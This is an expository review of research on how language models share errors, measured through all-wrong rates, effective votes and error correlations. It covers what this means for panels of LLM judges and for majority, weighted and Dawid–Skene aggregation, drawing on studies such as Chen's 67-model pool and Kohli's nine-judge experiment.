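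With free-text answers, the members of a panel can all be wrong and still disagree. Tieman and Markou therefore take the cases where all five members of a group are wrong and calculate how often they give the same wrong answer. If the wrong answers differ, someone looking at them would at least know there was a problem. With pass-or-fail verdicts, members who are all wrong always agree, because there is only one wrong verdict. The measure requires many cases where the whole group is wrong. Tieman and Markou tried all 501,942 possible groups of five from their 38 models and had to leave out GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, because too few groups were ever wrong together.

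β also limits what any clever way of using the panel can achieve. Chen's proof covers every method whose output is one of the members' answers. This includes majority and weighted votes, routers, which send each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly, and cascades, which ask a cheap model first and pass the question to a stronger one if the cheap model seems unsure. When every member is wrong, every available answer is wrong, so the method must fail on that item. Its accuracy can't exceed 1 − β. A perfect selector, which picked a correct answer whenever one existed, would reach exactly that figure, and its advantage over the best single model would be that model's error rate minus β. The limit does not apply if another model reads the answers and writes a new one.

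### Chen's study of 67 models

Chen measured β on a pool of 67 models from 21 providers, from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 down to small models with public weights. The main test was MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems whose final answers a program can check. All 67 models answered 330 of the problems, and all 67 were wrong on 17 of them, giving a β of 0.052. The best single model scored 83.6% and a perfect selector would have scored 94.8%, so choosing among the models' answers could have gained at most 11.2 percentage points.

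To test whether pairwise correlations would have predicted this, Chen fitted the model of normally distributed hidden scores. The mean φ was 0.53, which by the formula above makes the 67 models equivalent to 1.9 effective votes. But the hidden-score model uses the correlation between the hidden scores, which is higher than φ. This tetrachoric correlation, estimated from the two-by-two table of right and wrong answers, averaged 0.78.

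Without the correction, 0.53 is used as the hidden correlation, the predicted β is 0.0016, and the observed rate appears to be 32 times too high. An earlier version of Chen's analysis contained this mistake. With the corrected value of 0.78, the predicted β is 0.021, or about seven all-wrong problems, compared with the 17 observed. The observed rate is then about 2.5 times the prediction, with a 90% interval from 1.7 to 3.4.

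Chen tried to explain the remaining gap. Replacing the average correlation with a separate one for each pair of models raised the prediction only to 0.023, so averaging was not the main cause. A different statistical model, in which extreme joint failures are more common, predicted 0.026. Chen concludes that the whole pool fails together on some problems, to an extent that pairwise correlations don't capture.

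For example, suppose again that judges are wrong on 10% of items and have a φ of 0.33. One possibility is that every judge is wrong on the same 3.6% of items and errs independently on 6.7% of the rest. Nine judges will then all be wrong on 3.6% of items, and adding more will hardly change this. If the same error rate and φ come from normally distributed hidden scores, all nine will be wrong on only 0.5% of items, and the rate will keep falling towards zero as judges are added. For two judges, the joint error rate is 4% in both cases. The difference appears only in larger groups. Chen found the same pattern in random subsets of the 67 models, where the ratio of observed to predicted all-wrong rates rose from 1.0 for pairs to 2.5 for the full pool. The ratio of 2.5 should therefore not be applied to a panel of three or nine.

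Seventeen is also a small number of events. The 95% interval for β on MATH-500 runs from 0.030 to 0.081, and the estimates for other tasks are no more precise.

| Task | Models | Questions | All wrong | β | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67 | 330 | 17 | 0.052 | 0.030–0.081 |
| Hardest level of MATH | 67 | 298 | 13 | 0.044 | 0.023–0.073 |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 5 | 0.079 | 0.026–0.176 |
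| GPQA-Diamond, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 0 | 0 | up to 0.03 |
| GPQA-Diamond, free response | 18 | 79 | 10 | 0.127 | 0.062–0.220 |

The excess over the pairwise prediction appeared again on the hardest mathematics problems and in programming, where it was about threefold. A wrong answer key or a faulty grading program can also cause every model to be marked wrong on an item. Chen guarded against this in the programming test by keeping only problems whose published solution passed the grader.

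### Multiple choice and free response

GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. In the multiple-choice test, there was no question that all 52 models got wrong. Chen then removed the options and asked 18 models to write their own answers. All 18 were wrong on 10 of the 79 questions with complete results. Among the 11 models that took both versions, mean accuracy fell from 66% to 51%.

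Guessing probably explains much of the change. If 52 models guessed independently among four options, at least one would almost certainly be right, so a β near zero on a multiple-choice test does not mean that any model knew the answer. Pool size may also explain part of the difference, since 18 models have fewer chances than 52 to produce a right answer. Chen treats the format as decisive, which seems a little strong without a β for the same models in both formats.

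The free-response figure also depends on five language-model judges, which compared each answer with the reference answer and decided by majority vote whether it was correct. Chen cites their high agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.73 to 0.92) as evidence of reliability, but judges that make the same mistakes also agree with one another. β stayed above zero under every voting rule, but it rose to 0.241 when Chen required all the judges to accept an answer and fell to 0.038 when one acceptance was enough.

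### From answering to judging

Apart from those five graders, Chen's models answered questions and did not judge other models' work. A model may recognise a wrong solution to a problem it can't solve, especially if it has a reference answer, or accept a convincing but badly reasoned solution to a problem it can solve. So the 5.2% on MATH-500 can't serve as an estimate for a panel that grades mathematics. A judge panel's β has to be calculated from its own verdicts on items with gold labels.

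The format result is not enough to predict what to expect either. A pass-or-fail verdict has only two options, so nine judges that guessed independently would all be wrong on one item in 512, but that rate applies only if they are guessing. If all nine accept the same plausible false claim in a response, they can all be wrong together regardless of the number of options.

A panel that decides by majority vote can also be wrong when some of its members are right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a 2026 benchmark, tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly. The majority vote was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The vote was therefore wrong nearly ten times as often as all 15 models were wrong together. When models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of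 the time on average, which allowed them to outvote the models that were right.

Differences in accuracy can cause the same problem. Chen formed all 455 possible groups of three from a smaller pool of 15 models and found that, on average, a majority vote was less accurate than the group's best member. The loss was 2 percentage points on a mix of easier benchmarks and 10 on MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice exam, because weaker models outvoted a stronger one. When Chen instead chose models of similar accuracy on MMLU-Pro, three different models outscored three answers from the best one by an average of 2.7 points. The different models had a φ of 0.42, or about 1.6 effective votes, while repeated answers from the same model had a φ of 0.80, or about 1.2 effective votes. On MATH-500, the advantage was smaller and not statistically significant.

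It takes a large sample to show that a panel rarely fails as a whole. Even if the judges are never all wrong on the same item, a test needs about 370 items before the upper end of the 95% interval for β falls below 1%. For a panel that decides by majority vote, the vote's error rate on the same labelled items is more informative, because it includes both the items that every judge got wrong and those on which a wrong majority outvoted the rest.

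## Leaderboard studies of hundreds of models

Public leaderboards often keep every model's answer to every question, so researchers can compare the errors of hundreds of models without running any of them. Two studies from 2025 did this and found that language models share many of their errors, and that more accurate models share more. Later work on shared error builds on these studies and broadly supports the first finding, but the evidence for the second is narrower.

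Kim and colleagues used two leaderboards. The first, from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, covers models with public weights, many of which individuals had adapted from a developer's original. The researchers took its 500 most accurate models, dropped those without usable records, and kept at most five from any individual, which left 349 models with answers to 12,032 questions. The second, Stanford's HELM, provided 71 models from 15 companies, including commercial models, and 14,042 questions with four options each.

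When two models on the Hugging Face leaderboard both missed a question, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% expected by chance. On HELM, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% by chance. Agreement was above chance for every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM. Questions with one tempting wrong option probably account for part of the excess.

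A few pairs of models made almost identical mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, both missed about 22% of the HELM questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. Separately trained models are very unlikely to match this closely, so someone who picks judges from different companies may still get two versions of one model.

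In a small grading task in the same study, 20 models rated how well a résumé fitted a job description, from 1 to 10, for 1,800 combinations of résumé and job. People rated 450 of the combinations by the same criteria. The researchers subtracted the human rating from each model's rating and correlated these differences across pairs of models. The correlation was about 0.65 for a typical pair from different companies. Some of that correlation comes from the human ratings, because an unusually harsh one makes all the models look too generous.

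### Accuracy in the regressions

To find out which pairs agree most, Kim and colleagues fitted a regression to each dataset. It predicts a pair's agreement when both are wrong from the accuracy of each model, the product of the two accuracies, and whether the models share a company. The accuracies are standardised, so 0 means average and 1 means one standard deviation above average. For two HELM models from different companies, the result is

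predicted agreement = 0.602 + 0.055 · a₁ + 0.054 · a₂ + 0.026 · a₁ · a₂

If one model has average accuracy, raising the other's by one standard deviation adds about 5.5 percentage points. The last term, the interaction, adds 2.6 points when both models are one standard deviation above average, and subtracts 2.6 points when one is that far above and the other that far below.

On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the two accuracy coefficients were only 0.014 and 0.013, and the interaction was 0.023. That regression also controlled for the models' size and generation and for whether they shared a base architecture. Sharing an architecture or a company raised agreement. For the résumés, where accuracy means correlation with the human ratings, the accuracy coefficients were 0.015 and 0.028, and the interaction was 0.043. The table gives the values these equations predict for unrelated models. The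 last column is a correlation, and the other two are rates of agreement.

| Accuracy of the two models | Hugging Face | HELM | Résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both one standard deviation above average | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Both average | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| One above, one below | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Both one standard deviation below average | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.65 |

Only HELM shows a steady rise from weak pairs to strong ones. In the other two datasets strong pairs agree most, but weak pairs agree about as much as average ones, and the mismatched pairs agree least. Similar ability therefore seems to matter as well as high ability. (The equation exaggerates this somewhat, because the product of two below-average accuracies is positive.)

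The result also depends on the measure. Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis using the share of questions on which both models gave the same wrong answer, among those that at least one of them missed. On HELM, this share was still higher for pairs of strong models (0.32) than for pairs of weak ones (0.23). On Hugging Face, it was 0.26 for both.

The regressions treat every pair as an independent observation, although each HELM model appears in 70 of the 2,485 pairs. This makes the reported standard errors too small. Chen ran a regression on groups of three models and found that ignoring such overlap made the confidence interval about three times too narrow. The accuracy coefficients on HELM are about 40 times their standard errors, so they would still be statistically significant after a correction of that size.

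### Comparing models of similar strength

To limit the effect of differences in ability, Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models from the same Hugging Face leaderboard into five bands by accuracy. For each model, they calculated the average CAPA with models in its band from other developers. They did this on 11,828 questions from MMLU-Pro and on 23 tasks from Big-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems.

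Average CAPA rose with accuracy on both MMLU-Pro and Big-Bench Hard. The trend held in all 14 MMLU-Pro subjects and in most Big-Bench Hard tasks, which give noisier results because they have at most 250 questions each. Similarity was only slightly higher on the hardest questions, which Goel and colleagues take as evidence that difficulty does not explain the trend.

The trend also appeared when Goel and colleagues computed CAPA from hard predictions and when they used error consistency, so the stronger models' confidence can't be the whole explanation. The distance between the models' probability distributions stayed flat, but this measure doesn't adjust for accuracy, so it is weak evidence against the trend. CAPA's assumption that wrong answers are evenly spread is also unlikely to have created the rise, because it inflates scores most for models that are often wrong.

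Goel and colleagues also compared base models, which only continue text, with models turned into assistants by instruction tuning, which is training on requests and good responses. They paired models only within each group. CAPA rose with accuracy in both groups, but more steeply among the tuned models, which they suggest is because developers tune their models on similar datasets. The trend among tuned models is the relevant one for panels, because judges have to follow instructions.

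Goel and colleagues also looked at architecture. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which compare each word with the words before it, while Mamba models keep a running summary of the text. The researchers compared a Falcon3 Mamba model with a Falcon3 transformer of the same size, and compared both with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, whose accuracy was within five percentage points of the Mamba model's.

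| Pair | CAPA, base versions | CAPA, instruction-tuned versions |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 Mamba and Falcon3 transformer | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Llama | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Mistral | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Falcon3 transformer and Llama | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Falcon3 transformer and Mistral | 0.02 | 0.16 |

Goel and colleagues conclude that architecture may matter less than training data and fine-tuning. Tuning does have a large effect, with CAPA between different developers' models roughly four to seven times higher in the right-hand column. But their figures suggest that architecture may also matter. Replacing the Falcon transformer with the Falcon Mamba model cuts CAPA with Llama and Mistral by more than half in every case. With only one Mamba model, in two versions, it is hard to tell whether the architecture or some difference in training was responsible.

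### Limits of the 2025 evidence

Both studies drew on the Hugging Face leaderboard, so they confirm each other less than their size suggests. The HELM and résumé data provide separate evidence, but the résumé regression has only 190 pairs. Most of the models date from 2023 and 2024, and developers have since replaced them several times.

Both studies are also cross-sectional, comparing weaker and stronger models from roughly the same period. The stronger models tended to be larger and newer, and may have had more training data in common. The results therefore show that strong models were more alike at that time, but not that two developers' models become more alike as each developer improves its own. Testing that would require following the same developers through several generations of models.

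Some of the rise is almost inevitable among the weakest models. A model that knows very little is close to guessing on a question with ten options, and guesses coincide only by chance. As models improve, they begin to choose particular wrong options consistently, so two models can make the same mistake more often than chance would predict. A trend that begins with very weak models therefore can't show whether two judges that are right 95% of the time are more alike than two that are right 85% of the time.

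Another weakness of measuring agreement when both models are wrong is that the set of questions differs for each pair. Two strong models miss mainly hard questions, where the wrong answers may be more plausible. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong options are closer to the truth, and that models with higher accuracy may choose them for that reason.

All the leaderboard results come from multiple-choice questions. The rise in error consistency is the most relevant result for judges that only pass or fail a response.

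### Evidence from newer models

Measurements from 2026 show that models still share many errors. Chen reports a mean φ of 0.38 among 15 models on MMLU-Pro, 0.27 among 18 models in competitive programming, and 0.25 among 52 models on the multiple-choice version of GPQA-Diamond. These values are lower than the 0.53 on MATH-500 but still high enough to limit any panel to about four effective votes.

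The 15 models that had a φ of 0.38 on MMLU-Pro had a φ of 0.46 on a mix of easier benchmarks. The models were the same, so the difference must come from the questions. An increase in φ from one test to another therefore isn't enough to show that models are converging. Chen doesn't report whether φ rises with the accuracy of a pair of models.

Tieman and Markou used a score based on data compression to measure how differently two models generate text. With the pair's capability and the capability gap between its members both held constant, pairs with a higher score failed together slightly less often (correlation −0.15, interval −0.25 to −0.05). Capability therefore doesn't account for all of the variation between pairs.

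Models also often share errors outside multiple choice. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on Fermi estimation, the task of giving a rough figure for an unfamiliar quantity. The errors of single answers from two different models had a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.91 for two answers from the same model. At 0.59, thirty models would be equivalent to only 1.65 independent votes. A high level of shared error therefore does not require highly capable models.

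*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The correlation between errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. The average correlation hardly changed when the researchers removed questions whose answers the models might already have seen. Correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3, according to the paper.

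But a forecast's error is the forecast minus the outcome, and all forecasters share the same outcome. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if neither had copied the other or held any false belief. The 0.74 for Claude and Gemini is therefore not comparable with a φ of 0.74 between judges.

### A near-zero correlation between Claude and Gemini

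*Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026) reports almost no correlation for the same two families. In the study, 47 people put 62 open-ended questions to ten chat services and rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how faithfully it matched an expert-written reference answer. The researchers converted the ratings into a deviation, from 0% for a perfect match to 100% for the worst rating.

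Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged a deviation of 47% and Gemini 3 Flash 49%, while the other eight services fell between 78% and 81%. Across the 62 questions, Claude's and Gemini's deviations correlated at 0.12, or 0.09 after adjusting for question difficulty. Every pair among the other eight correlated at 0.85 or higher. Taken at face value, these results reverse the trend of 2025, because the two best models were the least alike.

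However, it is not good evidence about shared mistakes. The ratings measure distance from one particular answer, and Aledhari and colleagues say that a correct answer with a different structure or emphasis could be rated poorly. Eight well-known services did far worse than random ratings, which would give an average deviation of 50%. GPT-5.2 also scored no better than Llama 4 Maverick. These results suggest that the ratings reflect something other than correctness.

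Two of the eight similar services, ChatGPT and Copilot, ran the same model, GPT-5.2. The participants had collected the answers themselves before rating them, so they may have recognised some even with the names removed.

The correlation of 0.12 is also imprecise. With 62 questions, its 95% interval runs from about −0.13 to 0.36. Gemini's deviation ranged from 26% in reasoning to 83% in professional knowledge, while Claude's stayed between 40% and 55% across subjects. A low correlation between two such profiles shows that the services matched the references in different subjects, but a panel of Claude and Gemini judges could still make correlated errors when deciding whether an answer is right.

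### Fifteen models on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, from October 2026, offers a better test of recent models. It tested 15 models on 305 expert-reviewed multiple-choice questions with four options each. Accuracy ranged from 57.7% for Cohere's Command R to 90.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. There were 95 questions that every model got right and five that every model got wrong.

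Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option more often here (87%) than on HELM (60%), where questions also have four options. But the two figures are not directly comparable, because the 87% appears to be an average over questions and the HELM figure is an average over pairs of models.

The majority vote scored 84.3%, which was below the best model's 90.5% but above 11 of the 15 models and their average of about 75%. The paper concludes from the comparison with the best model that voting does not help. This is too strong, because voting would have helped someone who didn't know in advance which models were best. Shared errors still lowered the vote's accuracy, since a majority of 15 independent models with an average accuracy of 75% would be right about 98% of the time.

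*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* also grouped the models by how often they chose the same option. The four strongest formed a cluster, and Claude Opus was closer to Gemini than to Claude Sonnet. This doesn't show that stronger models err more alike, because the measure counts correct answers as agreement, and strong models would therefore cluster even if their errors were independent.

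None of these 2026 studies repeats the comparison across levels of ability in Kim et al. and Goel et al. The claim that stronger models make more similar mistakes is well supported for 2023 and 2024 models on multiple-choice tests. There is good evidence that current models also share many mistakes, but little evidence on whether more capable ones still share more.

### Higher correlation with fewer joint errors

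Even if correlation rises with capability, stronger judges can make fewer joint errors, because the number expected by chance falls quickly as accuracy improves. The table shows three invented pairs of judges, each grading 1,000 items. Both judges in a pair have the same error rate.

| Errors by each judge | φ | Joint errors if independent | Actual joint errors | First judge's errors that the second avoids |
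|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.2 | 160 | 208 | 192 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 10 | 55 | 45 |
| 20 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 14 | 6 |

From the first row to the last, φ more than triples while joint errors fall from 208 to 14. Joint errors had to fall regardless of correlation, because two judges that each make 20 errors can't share more than 20. But the second judge becomes less useful as a check, avoiding 48% of the first judge's errors in the top row and only about 30% in the bottom row. Assuming independence would underestimate the joint errors by less than a quarter in the top row and by a factor of about 35 in the bottom row.

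Gorbett and colleagues observed the same effect in real models. They compared models' yes-or-no answers about whether claims were true with the outputs of linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. They set the thresholds so that both methods accepted the same number of claims. With one type of probe, the error correlation between two models was 0.12 higher than with their answers, but false agreement fell from 14.5% to 8.8% of false claims. It fell because the probes were more accurate, which cut the overlap expected by chance from 10.5% to 4.6%. The part due to correlation was nearly the same, 4.0% for the answers and 4.2% for the probes.

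Kim and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they simulated a labour market in which firms used language models to rank applicants. The firms hired the best applicants most reliably when each used a recent model from one of five companies. These models were both more accurate and more correlated with each other than randomly selected models.

Joint errors fall this way only if the work stays equally difficult. If people give stronger judges harder material, each judge may again be wrong on 400 items in 1,000. With a φ of 0.5 instead of 0.2, the pair would share 280 errors instead of 208.

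## An experiment with nine judges from seven families

The leaderboard studies compared models answering exam questions. In May 2026, Kohli, a researcher at Apple, combined the verdicts of a panel of nine judges by majority vote. The panel was equivalent to about two independent votes, and it was less accurate than its best member on three of its four tests.

### The judges and the data

| Judge | Developer | Error rate on MNLI, the main dataset |
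|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Alibaba | 28.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 29.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 32.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | 33.2% |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | 33.8% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 35.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | OpenAI | 35.6% |

Three of the tests use natural language inference, the task of deciding what follows from a text. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). One SNLI item describes a woman wearing headphones on a bench and asks whether she is listening to music. Of 100 people, 93 answered neutral and 7 answered entailment. In AlphaNLI, the judge reads the beginning and end of a short story and picks the more likely of two explanations for what happened in between.

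The human labels come from ChaosNLI, a dataset for which Nie, Zhou and Bansal collected 100 labels per item (*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, 2020). Kohli used the most common label as the gold label and sampled 1,000 items from each of the three sets, split about equally among items with low, moderate and high disagreement between people. Every judge received the same prompt and replied with a single label at temperature 0, the setting at which a model gives its most probable answer.

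The models label sentence pairs in these datasets rather than grading another model's work. The fourth test, RewardBench, is closer to ordinary judging because the models choose the better of two responses to a prompt.

### The simulated independent panel

To find out how much independence would have helped, Kohli simulated a panel whose judges had the same individual error patterns as the real ones but voted independently. Kohli built three confusion matrices for each judge, one for each level of human disagreement, so that the simulation would account for ambiguous items being harder for everyone. Each matrix counts how often the judge gave each label when the gold label was entailment, neutral or contradiction.

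For each item, the simulation draws one vote for each of the nine judges independently, using the row of that judge's confusion matrix for the item's gold label. It then checks the majority vote against the gold label, and repeats this 10,000 times. Each simulated judge therefore overuses "contradiction" about as often as the real one does, but on different items.

Kohli then compared the real and simulated panels for each possible split of the nine votes. The table shows the splits in which the judges used at most two labels, which cover 889 of the 1,000 MNLI items.

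| Vote | Items | Majority right, real panel | Majority right, independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 319 | 90.9% | 100.0% |
| 8–1 | 178 | 78.7% | 99.9% |
| 7–2 | 132 | 62.9% | 99.1% |
| 6–3 | 144 | 64.6% | 94.4% |
| 5–4 | 116 | 46.6% | 72.1% |

Across all splits, the judges' actual majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with about 94% predicted if their errors were independent. Kohli calls the difference of 22.0 percentage points (95% interval 19.5 to 24.1) the Condorcet gap.

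The 94% is somewhat too high as an estimate of what nine independent judges would score. It is an average of the last column, weighted by how often the real panel produced each split, and the real panel was unanimous on almost a third of items. Independent judges with these error rates would be unanimous on about 3% and would have many more close votes. Weighting the predictions by the splits such judges would produce gives roughly 90%, which is still about 18 points above the real panel's score.

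### Results on the main dataset

The mean φ over the 36 pairs of judges was 0.391, with individual pairs ranging from 0.16 to 0.60. The panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent judges by the formula for effective votes (95% interval 2.07 to 2.31). Groups of five judges drawn from the nine averaged 1.96, so going from five judges to nine added about a fifth of an effective vote.

All nine judges were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If they erred independently, the expected number of items that all nine got wrong would be less than one. The panel was unanimous on 319 items, so the judges must have chosen the same wrong label on 29 of the 51 and split between the two wrong labels on the other 22. Those 29 items give an error rate of 9.1% on unanimous items, which Kohli puts at about 0.02% for independent judges.

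In about half of the 51 failures, the judges chose "contradiction" where people had chosen another label, although contradiction is the gold label for only 16.5% of the items. The judges seem to share a tendency to see conflict between sentences that people consider compatible.

The correlation was also high within each gold label, so it is not mainly a result of pooling items with different labels. The panel had 1.90 effective votes on entailment items, 2.40 on neutral ones and 1.85 on contradictions.

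The vote was 4.5 points more accurate than the average judge, at 67.5%, but only 0.2 points more accurate than the best one, Qwen3-32B. Removing one judge raised the panel's accuracy in six of nine cases. The largest gain, 1.3 points (interval 0.1 to 2.6), came from removing Gemini 2.5 Pro. That gain is probably partly luck, because it is the largest of nine differences.

### Other datasets and prompts

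| Test | Mean φ | Effective votes | Panel | Best judge | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The effective number of votes hardly changes while the panel's accuracy rises from 72% to 93%. The gap between predicted and actual accuracy shrinks from 22.0 points to 6.8, mainly because a more accurate panel has fewer errors left to correct. RewardBench has the smallest gap and the highest correlation, so the size of the gap doesn't reliably show how much the judges' errors overlap. All nine judges tended to prefer the first response shown, which may explain part of the overlap on RewardBench.

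Kohli also repeated the MNLI test with a reworded prompt, with the labels in reverse order, and at temperature 0.5, which makes the replies partly random. The panel was worth 2.15 to 2.17 votes in these versions, and its accuracy stayed between 71.8% and 72.9%. The prompt's wording and the label order therefore contribute little to the correlation.

Chain-of-thought, where a judge writes out its reasoning before it answers, made the errors more alike. Mean φ rose to 0.456, and the panel's effective number of independent votes fell to 1.94, with an interval that does not overlap the original one. Accuracy also fell, to 69.2%. Kohli attributes the greater similarity to shared reasoning amplifying shared errors, but the experiment did not examine the reasoning. The labels may also be partly responsible. Nie and colleagues report that people spent a median of 13 seconds on an MNLI item, so judges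 that reason at length may all reach a stricter reading than the quick one used for the gold label.

### Weighted votes and Dawid–Skene

A majority vote treats all judges alike. Accuracy-weighted voting gives more weight to judges with better records, which might recover some of the lost accuracy. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) credits Nitzan and Paroush with the optimal rule for independent voters choosing between two options, which gives a voter who is right with probability p the weight log(p / (1 − p)). Kohli instead used each judge's accuracy as its weight. Measuring that accuracy requires gold labels, and Kohli measured it on items other than the ones being scored.

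The weighted vote scored 72.2% on MNLI, against 72.0% for the plain majority, and changed nothing on the other three tests. Based on the error rates in the first table, the judges' accuracies range only from 64.4% to 71.8%, so the four best judges together weigh less than the five worst. On MNLI, the weights therefore can't overturn a 5–4 vote and can only break ties, of which there were 11. The optimal formula would have done little more, because only one of the 126 possible groups of four judges would outweigh the other five, by a small margin.

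Dawid–Skene, a 1979 method for combining the reports of fallible observers, needs no gold labels. It usually begins by treating the majority verdicts as correct and estimating each judge's confusion matrix from them. It then uses the matrices to recalculate the probability of each label on each item, re-estimates the matrices from those probabilities, and repeats these two steps until the results barely change. A judge that often confuses neutral with contradiction has little influence on that distinction.

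The recalculation multiplies together the probabilities of the nine votes, which is correct only if the judges err independently given the true label. When they share a mistake, the method counts the same evidence nine times. It then gives the wrong label a probability near 1 and lowers its rating of any judge that dissented and was right. On MNLI it scored 70.7%, below the plain majority vote. Its best result was on AlphaNLI, where it raised accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5% and closed 10.5% of the gap, the most either method achieved on any test.

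Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, show that the independence assumption can fail badly. In one of their examples, a method given the exact error rates of three judges assigns a probability close to 1 to the wrong label, because it ignores how the judges' votes depend on one another. They propose methods that estimate this dependence, and report better results than classical methods on relevance, toxicity and summarisation tasks with six judges.

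Kohli tried one method of this kind, which uses error correlations to give less weight to redundant judges. It closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but scored 86.2% on AlphaNLI, below a plain majority vote. Kohli considers the method unstable and excludes it from the claim that established methods close at most 11% of the gap.

Kohli concludes that the judges are the limiting factor and that no weighting scheme could get a third vote from them. The experiment supports this for accuracy weights and Dawid–Skene, but not for every weighting scheme. Giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 all the weight on SNLI, which is also a weighting scheme, closes 46% of the gap.

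### The choice of the best judge

Kohli picked the best judge on each test using the same gold labels used to score it, and acknowledges that a user would not normally have this information. The choice is close to arbitrary on MNLI, because Qwen3-32B was only 1.7 points ahead of Llama 4 Maverick and sampling error on 1,000 items is about 1.4 points for each judge.

The best judge also changes with the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best on SNLI, where it outscored the panel by 6.5 points, but on MNLI it was right only 68.3% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the panel. The rankings of newer models vary just as much. When Li and colleagues tested 32 of them in September 2026, Grok 4.6 came last on MNLI and first on AlphaNLI.

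On SNLI, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 points, which is too large a lead to be an effect of picking that judge after seeing the results. But replacing a panel with one judge is safe only after checking the judges on labelled items from the same task. Without those labels, the panel was a better choice than a judge picked at random.

### Ambiguous items

The MNLI and SNLI items are not typical of those datasets. Nie and colleagues chose them because the original five annotators had split three to two, which happened on roughly one item in six. With 100 new labels, the majority changed on 32% of the MNLI items and 25% of the SNLI items. (AlphaNLI includes its whole development set, and the majority there changed on 11%.)

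The majority label from 100 people can also change when a different 100 people do the labeling. Nie and colleagues had a second group of 100 label 200 items from each set, and its majority matched the first group's on 86% of MNLI items, 94% of SNLI items and 97% of AlphaNLI items. The 94% predicted for an independent panel on MNLI is therefore higher than the second group's score. The actual panel scored 22 points below that prediction and 14 points below the second group.

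Some of the 51 items that every judge missed may not be mistakes. On 22 of them, fewer than half of the annotators had chosen the gold label, and across all 51 an average of 35% had given the panel's answer. The annotators also read definitions of the labels, such as "definitely correct" for entailment, while the judges were given only the labels' names. All nine judges might therefore place the boundary between labels differently from the annotators, which would count as shared error.

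The number of effective votes was low even without ambiguous items. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel had 2.67 effective votes. It had the fewest of the four tests on RewardBench, where the gold labels do not come from a divided crowd.

Code provides a further check, because running a program can show whether it works. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, had seven judges from seven developers assess 3,241 programs without running them, and used the results of a full set of tests as gold labels. Mean φ was 0.28 and the panel was worth 2.61 votes. The panel was right on 82.4% of the programs, while the individual judges' accuracies ranged from 58.5% to 87.2%, so part of the gap between the panel and the best judge comes from weak judges outvoting strong ones.

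Li and colleagues compared the share of judges that chose each label with the share of people who chose it, rather than using a single gold label. Their 32 judges came as close to the human shares as 2.3 randomly drawn people would on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. A different measure, based on how varied the judges' departures from the human shares were, gave 4.2 to 6.5. The figure depends on what the panel is supposed to reproduce, but all of these estimates are far below 32.

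### Difficulty for people and for models

Kohli's simulation treats all items with the same gold label and a similar level of human disagreement as equally hard. But people may agree completely on an item that is hard for every model, for instance because it contains a double negative. The simulation would count the resulting joint errors as a lack of independence.

Using three levels of human disagreement, Kohli estimates that shared difficulty explains only 6.8% of the gap on MNLI. With ten levels, the estimate doubles to 13.5%, and on one of the datasets it reaches about a third. This increase suggests that the three-level estimate is too low, and even ten levels would miss any difficulty that affects models but not people.

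In a separate test that didn't use the simulation, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar human disagreement. This preserves each judge's error rate but removes any link between the judges' errors beyond human disagreement. Mean φ averaged 0.06 over 10,000 shuffles and never came near the observed 0.391, so human disagreement accounts for only a small part of the correlation. The rest could come from items that are hard for models in general or from false beliefs that the models share, but the experiment can't separate these two causes.

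The distinction makes no immediate difference to someone who relies on the vote. φ, the 51 items that all nine judges missed and the 9.1% error rate on unanimous items are direct counts, so a better control for difficulty would not change them, but it would change how much of the gap Kohli can attribute to shared mistakes.

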